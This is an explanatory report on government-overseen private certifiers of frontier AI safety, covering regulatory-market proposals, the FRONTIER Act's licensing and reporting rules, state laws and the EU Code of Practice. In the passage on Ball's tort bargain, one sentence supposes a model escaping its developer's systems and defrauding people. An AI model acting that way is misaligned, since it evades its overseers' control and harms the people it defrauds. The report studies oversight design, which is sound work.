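# Private certifiers of frontier AI safety under government oversight: how power is delegated and how it fails

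## What is a private certifier overseen by government?

A private certifier is an organisation outside government that examines a company or product and issues a finding that other people rely on. Such bodies inspect ships, check company accounts and decide which vegetables may carry an organic label. In many of these trades, a public agency oversees the certifiers. It decides who may do the work, reviews how well they do it, and can withdraw their permission. Lawmakers in California, Connecticut and the US Congress have proposed a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence, including "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. California went first, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that the state now has a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private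 bodies that can assess AI systems and models.

Four parties take part. The developer is the company that builds the model. The certifier examines the model, the company's written rules for managing catastrophic risk (its safety framework), or both, and issues a finding. The overseer is the government authority that licenses the certifier, and its staff may never look at a model. The fourth party is everyone who relies on the finding but can't check it, such as a hospital that buys the system, a member of the public, or a judge deciding after an accident whether the developer took enough care.

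Several related terms are easy to confuse. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as how much it would help an amateur make a toxin. An audit compares a company's conduct with a rule, which may be a statute or only the company's own safety framework. Certification is a verdict that a model or company meets a standard. Accreditation is a verdict that a certifier is competent and independent enough for the job. A licence is permission that a business must hold before it can legally trade. In the schemes for AI, the certifier usually needs a licence, but the model does not.

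Some organizations called certifiers assess models without certifying them. A certificate gives readers a yes or a no, but they may have to reach their own conclusion from an assessment. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, can report what it found and leave readers to judge whether that is good enough. California's bill seems to have moved from certification toward assessment while legislators worked on it. The March 2025 version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gave developers civil immunity for harms from a model that a private body had certified. Senator Jerry McNerney's office uses the term "independent assessments" to describe the law as signed.

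### Four powers that a government can hand over

A government can delegate any or all of four powers to a private certifier: setting the standard, testing, deciding whether the result is good enough, and enforcing the decision. In the yearly roadworthiness test for British cars, for example, the government writes the list of what must work, a private garage does the testing and decides pass or fail, and the police deal with drivers who have no valid pass.

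American stockbroking is near the other end of the range. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private membership body of securities dealers. FINRA writes rules for its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion shuts a dealer out of the market. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve each rule and supervises how FINRA governs itself.

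Setting the standard involves two jobs. The first is to name the outcome, for instance that a model must not make a biological weapon easier to build than existing tools already do. The second is to turn that outcome into instructions an engineer can follow, which specify what attacks to try on the model, for how long, and what counts as a failure. Most of the argument for private certifiers in AI is about who should do the second job.

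### The case for a regulatory market

Hadfield worked out the case with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, which would be among the certifiers' clients. They published a first version in 2019, when both had posts at OpenAI, and the full statement in 2026. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) begin with two shortages, which they call deficits.

The government has the technical deficit. Legislators can require a developer to manage its risks, but they cannot specify what this means in practice as fast as the technology changes. Hadfield compares AI with medicines. A drug company knows from an established science which risks to look for and how to run the statistics of a clinical trial. Red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to see what harm it can be made to cause, has no such science yet. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded,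 required some developers to report their red-team results but did not specify which tests they should run.

China complicates this claim because its standards body has set numerical requirements. A developer must keep two banks of at least 500 test questions each, and its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark, who report these figures, add that nobody knows how the requirements affect the quality and cost of the systems. So a government can write a precise rule but may lack a good reason to believe that a model that passes is safe, and a private certifier would need that reason just as much.

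Leaving regulation to industry creates a democratic deficit. When governments cannot write detailed rules, they leave them to industry standards bodies or developers, who then also make the value judgements involved. Hadfield and Clark's 2023 draft of *Regulatory Markets* contrasts two examples. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, produced safety standards for steam boilers, which sometimes exploded on riverboats. Everyone wanted to prevent explosions, so engineers could settle the matter among themselves. In 2021 the International Organization for Standardization published a technical report on bias in AI systems that included a set of statistical measures. People disagree about what counts as discrimination, and elsewhere in the economy judges, juries and specialised regulators decide it. The question of how much useful biology a model should withhold to hinder a few potential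 terrorists looks more like the bias question than the boiler question.

Hadfield and Clark propose a "regulatory market" with three kinds of actor. A government sets the outcomes. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, win a licence by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes. Developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on how much safety they deliver, since the licence is meant to fix that for all of them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) distinguishes this arrangement from self-regulation because the government, not the regulated company, chooses the goal. It also differs from ordinary performance-based regulation because an independent regulator, rather than the regulated company, works out how to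 meet that goal.

The market is meant to attract investment in tools for inspecting advanced AI. Hadfield and Clark expect that these tools will often be AI systems themselves and expensive to invent. If developers have to buy inspection, investors have a reason to fund that work. Hadfield and Clark doubt that civil servants could do it instead, even if governments managed to hire top engineers, because it is "just not what the public sector is good at". They offer little evidence for this, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023 to evaluate advanced models, is at least a partial counterexample.

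One detailed example deals with the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. In it, the government announces when it will start to license red-teaming firms and sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one. It appoints a group of experts to judge the applicants. The experts begin with one broad principle, that a firm's work must warrant "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks on the model will not make non-state groups any better at producing listed toxins. The experts also decide what "high confidence" means. They re-examine the licensed firms often in the early years and add more exact requirements or metrics as they learn.

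This case is much harder than the others in the paper. A government can compare private regulators of self-driving cars by counting their clients' crashes, but it cannot compare certifiers by counting biological attacks, and nobody would want to wait for attacks to provide the data. The expert group therefore has to judge the certifiers' methods, which requires much of the expertise that government turned to certifiers because it lacked. Hadfield partly agrees, saying that governments would need technical capacity, though of a different kind or amount than if they regulated developers directly, and that the integrity of the whole model "rests entirely on the capacity of government to regulate" the private regulators.

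Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government might watch five or ten private regulators where it would otherwise have to watch 1,000 companies. The frontier has far fewer companies than that. Hadfield and Clark also warn that where only two or three firms develop a type of AI, a competitive market of regulators would be hard to sustain.

### Ball's bargain and Fathom's bills

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows openly from Hadfield and Clark but replaces compulsion with a bargain. Ball regards tort law, under which people sue over wrongful injury, as America's default way of governing frontier AI development, and a poor one when a customer's misuse causes the harm. Victims of a phone scam cannot sue the phone company. If victims of similar misuse could sue AI developers, judges and juries with no special knowledge would set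 the first real safety standards, based on the facts of whichever lawsuit came first.

Under the proposal, a legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that are technically credible and have shown their independence from industry. Developers may choose whether to sign up with one. The private body publishes technical standards for safety and security, certifies the developers that meet them, and audits each one every year. A certified developer gains protection from tort suits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body can withdraw the protection if the developer breaks the standards. The commission periodically audits and re-licenses the private bodies. It can also revoke a body's licence, in which case every developer certified by that body loses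 its protection. Ball intends this threat to deter lax certification.

Even with this protection, people can still sue if a model escapes from its developer's own systems and starts to defraud them. Civil rights and consumer protection statutes also still apply. Ball would also have the certifier examine the whole company, including its research practices and internal processes, because developers now change their models almost weekly and a verdict on one version is soon out of date.

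The two proposals divide the powers as follows, with FINRA for comparison:

| | Regulatory market (Hadfield and Clark) | Opt-in scheme (Ball) | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Government | Legislature, in general terms | Congress and the SEC |
| Technical rules | Private regulator | Private body | FINRA, with SEC approval |
| Testing | Private regulator | Private body | FINRA |
| Decision | Private regulator | Private body | FINRA |
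| Enforcement | Fines from the private regulator; government penalties for a developer that has none | Loss of the certificate and of the protection from lawsuits | Fines, suspension or expulsion by FINRA; SEC action under securities law |
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory |

Ball disagrees with Hadfield and Clark about when government should set the required outcome. In their market, a government decides how much risk is acceptable before it licenses any private regulator. Ball's commission would ideally judge applicants on technical capability alone and would have no broad power to make rules. He leaves specific targets, such as a number of harmful incidents, to lawmakers at a later date, when there is more data. He is reasonably worried about mission creep and political interference, but his choice leaves much of the democratic deficit in place. Joining his scheme is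 also voluntary, and he treats each developer's decision to join or stay out as a kind of market test between the scheme and ordinary liability. That test would show which option developers prefer, but not whether that option prevents more harm.

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he published the paper, brought the idea to legislatures. In *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, Andrew Freedman traces the proposal to a review of how the United States had governed earlier new technologies. "Multistakeholder regulatory organizations" was the original name for what bills now call IVOs. A California State Assembly analysis lists Fathom as the sponsor of SB 813, and in California a sponsor is usually the outside group that brings a bill to a legislator. By October 2025, Fathom was looking for lawmakers in other states to introduce similar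 bills, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Connecticut's legislature has since passed a voluntary pilot, and Fathom welcomed the state as the second to advance the model.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* combines elements of the two papers. Developers opt in, as Ball wanted, and get a trusted signal and some legal clarity in return. But the government sets the outcome-based standards, as Hadfield and Clark wanted. Fathom also insists that the builder, tester and standard-setter be three separate entities, whereas Ball's private bodies would both write the technical standards and test against them. Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and accepts no corporate donations, including from frontier developers.

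### Where the chain of trust can break

The public receives findings about an AI model through a chain of trust. The public trusts the overseer to license good certifiers, the overseer trusts the certifiers' reports, and the certifiers have to trust much of what the developer shows them.

The link between certifier and developer fails when the developer withholds documents or changes the model after the test. Hadfield points out that people who test a proprietary model through its online interface find it hard to tell whether the developer later changed it, or even which model answered a given question. The link between overseer and certifier fails when the certifier is lenient with a client, or when an honest certifier relies on a bad test. The overseer may not be able to tell which of the two has happened.

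Hadfield and Clark give two examples of how government oversight can fail the public. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the law shielded credit rating agencies from liability for wrong ratings, and no government body formally oversaw them. The US Federal Aviation Administration did have a duty to oversee safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had too little money to do so properly, and government inspectors had reported this before the two crashes. Hadfield and Clark also fear that politicians will start to dictate details after a scandal, and that developers will then stop taking the private regulator seriously. Even when the certifier and the government both do their jobs, readers can read too much into a finding. For example, an audit confirming that a company followed its own safety framework is not evidence that the framework is any good.

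Hadfield and Clark classify bribery as a form of capture, along with lobbying and shared professional networks. Distinguishing three kinds of failure is useful because they need different remedies.

Capture means that a certifier or an overseer has come to serve the industry, usually without any crime. For example, a building inspector may have spent fifteen years on the sites of the same few builders, hope to work for one of them some day, and sincerely believe that their shortcuts are harmless. A police investigation would find nothing, but replacing the inspector might help.

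An incentive distortion is a rule about payment, selection or liability that makes leniency more profitable than accuracy. British drivers, for example, choose and pay the garage that tests their car, so a mechanic who fails many cars may lose customers to other garages, even if every failure was correct. Replacing the mechanic would not fix this, because the next one would face the same rule. A garage that also sells repairs has the opposite incentive, to fail sound cars.

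Corruption is knowing falsification, bribery or the theft of confidential information. A driving examiner who takes cash to pass a candidate who cannot drive is corrupt, and so is the candidate who pays. Investigators and prosecutors are the right people to deal with corruption.

Hadfield relies on the threat of losing a licence to keep private regulators honest. A regulator's market share "drops to zero" if the government finds that it missed its goals or took bribes. She thinks capture is probably no more likely than with public regulators, and perhaps less likely. The threat should deter a certifier who knows the work is bad, but it will have less effect on the sincere building inspector, who believes the work is good. It also requires back-checks, in which someone independent repeats a certifier's work to see whether the finding was true. Without them, the overseer may learn of a wrong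 finding only from an accident.

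## What do current laws and bills hand to private certifiers?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, sets out in detail how an IVO would get its licence, what it would examine and whom it would tell. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in July 2026 and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

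Under the July text, an IVO would test a developer's safeguards and judge whether they are good enough. It would also choose many of its own methods, and so set part of the standard. The government would keep almost all of the enforcement. Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) on an earlier draft, defends the use of private bodies by arguing that they are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technologies as the developers. Daniel King supports the bill for a similar reason in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. He argues that licensing organisations to judge each developer's safeguards avoids fixing technical standards in a statute.

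### Which developers would have to hire an IVO

The bill defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and a frontier developer as any company that has trained one or started to. How many duties a frontier developer has depends on its revenue and its spending on AI development. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Revenue and spending are both totalled over the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. Spending on security and evaluation counts as spending on AI development.

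Only very large developers, those that meet both financial tests, would have to hire an IVO. A laboratory that spent $15 billion on research while earning $2 billion would be exempt, however dangerous its model, though it would still need the yearly audit that the bill requires of large developers. The exemption seems strange in a law about catastrophic risk, since a new company can build a powerful model well before it has much to sell.

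The compute threshold may exclude more than the financial ones do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier.

How far this takes them outside the bill depends partly on how compute is counted. The bill counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. If a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the first run and another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, it has built a frontier model, though neither stage would be enough alone. Kaplan's models therefore stay below the threshold only if the totals include that later work. It is less clear whether a company that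 fine-tunes somebody else's model must count the original run. The definition also doesn't mention the compute used to train an older model whose outputs a developer uses as training data.

A developer with one model above the threshold and five below it would be a frontier developer, but its safety framework would have to cover only the model above the threshold. The bill also defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models. So an IVO might have to examine an older, larger model and have no mandate to examine a newer, more capable one trained with less compute.

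The overseer could not fix this by regulation. The bill directs it to consider more efficient algorithms when it reviews the thresholds, but allows it only to raise them. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model needs less compute, so the thresholds would have to be lowered, which only Congress could do.

### How an organisation would win and lose a licence

The overseer would be a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to issue rules for licensing IVOs, minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and criteria for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to matter. The commentary *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that only a single line among the definitions creates this office. The July text gives it no appropriation and no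 authority to hire. The Under Secretary could charge large developers a registration fee, but only enough to cover the cost of running the register.

An organisation applying for a licence would have to submit a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it would use to judge a developer's safeguards, and how it would keep both up to date. The plan would also have to explain how the applicant would prescribe corrections and check that developers make them, and list the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. An IVO could hire a specialist, for example to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

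Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves the details to the licensing rules, which must at least require IVOs to report their funding sources and to audit their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary would also have to find every part of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

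No plan could strictly satisfy this second finding. An IVO can examine a developer and recommend changes, but it cannot make the developer adopt them, so no method of assessment can *ensure* that a model is acceptably safe. The Under Secretary would have to either read "ensure" loosely or refuse every applicant. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on the decision, much like the expert group in Hadfield and Clark's example of licensed red-teaming firms.

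The licensing rules would also have to list findings that oblige the Under Secretary to revoke a licence. The bill names six:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the industry.
- Models that it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.
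- Technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to comply with its duties under the section on independent verification.

Under an exception to the fourth ground, an IVO keeps its licence if it had identified the weakness in a report and recommended an adequate correction, and the failure happened because the developer did not make that correction. This gives IVOs a good reason to report weaknesses. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, and a developer that receives 200 recommendations may find it hard to tell which ones matter.

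Read literally, the last ground is oddly strict, because an IVO would lose its licence for filing one report a day late. An overseer with only two or three IVOs to choose from is unlikely to revoke a licence for that, and the bill gives it few milder options. The bill sets fines for developers that break the verification rules but none for IVOs. It forbids an IVO to knowingly misrepresent anything important, but an IVO that did so would risk only the loss of its licence, liability under the general law on false statements to the government, and lawsuits allowed by a very narrow exception to the immunity the bill gives it.

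None of this would happen quickly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. The bill sets no date for the first licence, but very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO from the day the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. If that took until March 2028, developers could wait until March 2029. A company that became very large after that would have 90 days.

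### One assessment, day by day

The IVO would assess the developer continuously and report on a schedule it chooses, but at least every six months. It would assess more than a single model, covering the developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to the risks it finds. The assessment would include models used only inside the company, which matters because a developer may run its strongest model internally for months before releasing it to customers.

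An IVO must send its finished report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer gets no formal chance to soften the text before the government sees it. However, the bill does not stop the IVO and the developer from discussing drafts. The report must explain what the IVO examined, any limits on its access, the weaknesses it found and the corrections it recommends. A senior officer signs it and certifies that it leaves out nothing important and that the IVO has no conflict of interest.

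By 15 October, the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days, until 22 October at the latest, to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. By 31 October, the developer must file its own report with the Under Secretary, containing its safety framework, a summary of the IVO's findings and the IVO's opinion. The next full report is due by 1 April.

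A shorter cycle applies when something changes between reports. If the IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, that its recommended corrections would no longer be enough, or that something the developer told the government has become misleading, it has seven days to submit a supplemental report. The two sets of deadlines compare as follows:

| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
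|---|---|---|
| IVO reports to the Under Secretary and developer | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Developer replies to the IVO | By day 14 | By day 7 |
| IVO gives its opinion on the reply | By day 21 | By day 14 |
| Developer files with the Under Secretary | By day 30 | By day 21 |
| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | By day 30 | No duty to publish |

The last row shows a weakness in the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. The duty to publish covers only regular reports. If an IVO found a developer's safeguards adequate in October and withdrew that finding in a supplemental report in November, the public would eventually learn of the finding, but no one would have to publish the withdrawal. The bill also doesn't require anyone to publish the IVO's opinion on the developer's reply, so readers could see what was wrong, with redactions, and still not know whether the IVO thought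 the response was good enough.

The IVO sends that opinion to the developer, which passes it to the Under Secretary. Two checks limit the risk of sending it through the developer. A developer that misrepresents something important in its filing faces a fine of up to $1 million for each day of the violation, and the Under Secretary can demand the full assessment and supporting material at any time.

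The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier finding. This back-check is one of the better parts of the bill, but the Under Secretary has no duty to order one. The bill also doesn't require a different IVO to do it, and a back-check by the organisation that made the first finding would be much less useful.

### What happens when a developer ignores its IVO

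An IVO could not block a release, and a developer would not need a favourable report before launching a model. If a developer released a new model the week after a regular report, the IVO might not report on it for nearly six months, unless the IVO saw grounds for a supplemental report or the Under Secretary ordered an extra one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for leaving the initial decision to release a model with the developer.

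A developer that rejects a recommendation may face no penalty. The bill requires developers to hire an IVO, grant access, reply to reports and file documents, and it sets fines for failing to do so. But it does not expressly require them to make the corrections or reach the acceptable level of risk mitigation. If a developer replied on day 14 that it would fix only half of the problems, and the IVO called this inadequate on day 21, the developer could file both documents on time and proceed as planned.

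The Under Secretary might narrow this gap by regulation. The bill lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and large developers must comply with their own frameworks. One of those requirements could be that developers make the corrections an IVO recommends. Developers would probably challenge such a rule in court, and the bill does not make clear who would win.

In the most serious cases, the bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, the Under Secretary's superior. If an IVO determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary does not need a referral, and so could also act on information from elsewhere, and could act even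 if the Under Secretary disagreed.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer can ask for a hearing within the first 10 days of the order, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days, after which the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Violating either kind of order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to 10 years.

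These strong powers reach further than the IVO's mandate in one respect. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers later models that a developer trains in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. But the powers apply only when the risk is "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". A finding of inadequate safeguards would not be enough without an imminent risk. The bill also bars every other federal official, including the President, from using any other route to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

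The IVO can therefore report a danger but cannot itself stop a product. Whether that is enough depends on how willing a Secretary of Commerce would be to stop a major company's product based on a private body's forecast, probably before anyone had been hurt.

### The yearly audit by someone without a licence

All large developers need a third party to audit them every year, starting a year after the bill becomes law or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its own published safety framework, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Only "very large" developers also need an IVO's assessment.

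An auditor needs no licence from the Under Secretary. The bill requires auditors to be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but in practice the developer decides who qualifies. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The section on IVOs does not ban such fees, although the Under Secretary could do so in the licensing rules.

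The auditor would also work under tighter restrictions than an IVO. A developer could limit the auditor's note-taking, forbid it to copy or remove material, and require it to read documents on the company's premises. A developer could impose only reasonable and narrowly tailored security measures on an IVO, which would have to describe any material limits on its access.

The text is unclear about how much of the audit the government would see. One provision gives the Under Secretary a redacted report, but another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. Lawyers could reconcile the two, but an overseer shouldn't have to rely on them to find out whether an audit was good.

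A very large developer might therefore choose three sets of outsiders to review its work. These would be the IVO, the auditor, and a third party that assesses whether its models will exceed its own risk thresholds and whether its safeguards work. The developer's framework must explain how it uses this third party.

### From the June draft to the November revision

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years and created a voluntary federal programme for testing models. It would also have protected employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

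The July bill has no such protection for whistleblowers, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation also criticise. This could also hurt an IVO, because an employee may know about a failed test that the company has not mentioned. The bill sets no end date for its limits on state law, which would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers about catastrophic risk in the areas of transparency, incident reports, and outside audits or verification. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets of this clause. Voluntary state schemes might survive, since the clause covers only laws that impose obligations.

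Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the news outlet Transformer reported that the revised bill would not override stronger state laws. This is the change that matters most for the states. The bill would still create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. If Congress passed it in that form, a developer might have to satisfy both a federal regime and a state's auditors.

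### What the states have passed

Among the main state laws on frontier models, only Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits. In June 2026, DLA Piper compared it with the California and New York laws and found it the closest parallel to the federal plan for IVOs. Governor JB Pritzker signed it the following month. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so there are no completed ones yet to show whether the system works.

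California's law for IVOs, SB 813, took the legislature more than a year to pass. It is separate from SB 53, the state's law on publishing safety frameworks. The March 2025 version of SB 813, which would have given certified developers immunity, was close to Ball's bargain. The state's Attorney General would have overseen the system and designated the private bodies, which would have set the technical standards and judged whether developers met them.

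The voluntary scheme that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 delegates less, since it provides for assessments. A buyer or a court can learn something useful about a model from an assessment, but a developer that expects a bad one can decline to take part. Assessors therefore depend on developers wanting their services. This was also true in 2025, when the bill offered immunity to attract developers.

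Connecticut's voluntary pilot could show whether credible certifiers apply, what they charge and how much developers let them see. It is less likely to show whether certification makes models safer, because the developers that volunteer may well be those that already expect to do well. If a careful company joins and a careless one stays out, a later difference in their safety records would be weak evidence of the certifier's effect.

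Virginia's law on IVOs only directs state officials to study the idea and, as DLA Piper explains, imposes no requirements on anyone else. It does not license or establish IVOs, so Virginia should not be counted as a state that uses private certifiers.

### External evaluators in the European Union

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus among US states and other jurisdictions that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. There is less agreement about who should check them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The European Commission can raise or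 lower that figure and can also designate a model that falls below it.

Developers may show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, or by other means. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and proper information security, and must agree to keep commercial secrets.

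Two exceptions weaken this rule. A developer doesn't need outsiders if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already been through the process. Nor does it need them if it looked early enough and found nobody suitable. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

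The second exception is reasonable while few people can do this work, but a developer benefits from finding every candidate unsuitable. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO begins only a year after the overseer has licensed one with spare capacity, so the government decides whether a competent certifier exists. Under the Code, the developer makes the first judgement and explains it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

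The external evaluators also have a narrower job than an IVO. They test a model for particular risks and do not have to decide whether the developer's whole system of safeguards is adequate. The developer includes any available evaluators' reports in a larger report to the AI Office. If the Commission is not satisfied, it can ask for more information, evaluate the model itself and, since August 2026, restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

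The table compares the EU's evaluators with the two kinds of outside reviewer in the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| | IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Yearly auditor under the FRONTIER Act | External evaluator under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the standard | Congress sets the outcome and the Under Secretary minimum rules; the IVO proposes methods | The developer, in its own framework, above the Under Secretary's minimum | The AI Act and the Code set duties; the developer defines its acceptable level of risk |
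| Licenses the reviewer | Under Secretary | Nobody | Nobody |
| Chooses the reviewer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Pays | Developer, which has to retain the IVO | Developer | No rule in the Code |
| Sees the report | Developer and Under Secretary in full; the public with redactions | Developer in full; the public with redactions; unclear for the Under Secretary | Developer; the AI Office receives available reports |
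| Can stop a release | Developer, or the Secretary of Commerce if the risk is imminent | Developer, or the Secretary of Commerce if the risk is imminent | Developer, or the European Commission |

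## Who decides how safe is safe enough?

A law can regulate a dangerous product by prescribing a method or by requiring an outcome. A building code that specifies the thickness of a fire door prescribes a method. An inspector can check the thickness with a ruler, but a thinner door made of a better material will fail the inspection. If the code instead requires the outcome that the door hold back a fire for 30 minutes, manufacturers can choose how to meet it, but someone needs a furnace to test the door.

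Under the proposals for private certifiers, the government sets the safety outcomes that AI developers must achieve, and certifiers work out how to tell whether a developer has achieved them. King defends this division by arguing that criteria suited to today's models will mislead regulators later. The model itself might even stop being the right thing to regulate, if most of the danger came to depend on how customers adapt it. King would therefore have outside experts "take ownership of technical decision-making".

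Delegating to private certifiers works best when people agree on how to measure the outcome. Hadfield and Clark would let a government state the outcome it wants as a metric, such as the number of fraudulent transactions a bank approves, or as a principle, such as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents for self-driving cars. A certifier's job is technical if it receives a metric, but if it receives a principle, it must also decide what counts as "reasonably low".

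Unlike aviation regulation, the FRONTIER Act doesn't set a numerical limit on risk. Aviation regulators ask manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems is likely no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can disagree about whether a design meets that figure, but they don't have to decide how many deaths to accept in exchange for cheaper tickets.

### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

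Under the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer has reduced risk enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this the benchmark for IVO assessments in its summary.

Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $20 billion a year, and the only catastrophe it could cause is a pandemic that kills a million people. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so the pandemic would cost $13 trillion. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it in a given year, the expected loss is $1.3 billion and the model easily passes a cost-benefit test. It still passes at 1 in 1,000, where the expected loss is $13 billion, but fails at 1 in 100, where the expected loss is $130 billion.

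Nobody can currently tell these three probabilities apart with much confidence. Two honest IVOs could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake in its tests.

Better science might narrow that gap, but it would not settle questions of value. Is a pandemic that kills a million people worse than a million separate deaths? Do benefits count if people could get them from a rival's model? Can savings for the model's users make up for a risk to people who never use it? The bill does not settle these questions or put a price on a life, so the IVO would have to do both.

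The comparison also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. In the example, a model worth $200 billion a year would pass with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing a million people. It is hard to imagine Congress explicitly voting for that. An IVO might well refuse it too, but it would then be enforcing a limit on risk that Congress had not enacted.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If criminals used a model to steal $5 billion in a million separate frauds, the IVO could count all of the model's benefits but would count none of that loss as catastrophic risk.

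### What the overseer can take back

The Under Secretary could take back some of this judgement through the licensing rules, which must include minimum requirements for assessments. The rules could, for example, require each IVO to put the same value on a life, or to fail any model whose probability of causing a disaster is above a stated level. The Under Secretary must also approve the metrics in each IVO's plan.

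Whether such a number appears in the rules or in an IVO's plan affects who gets a say in it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to make rules by the usual federal procedure, which lets the public see a draft and object to it. It doesn't require anyone to publish an IVO's plan or invite comments on it. If the number appeared only in the plan, a private organisation would have chosen it with one official's agreement. The Under Secretary could also leave the number out of both and just repeat the phrase about acceptable levels of mitigation.

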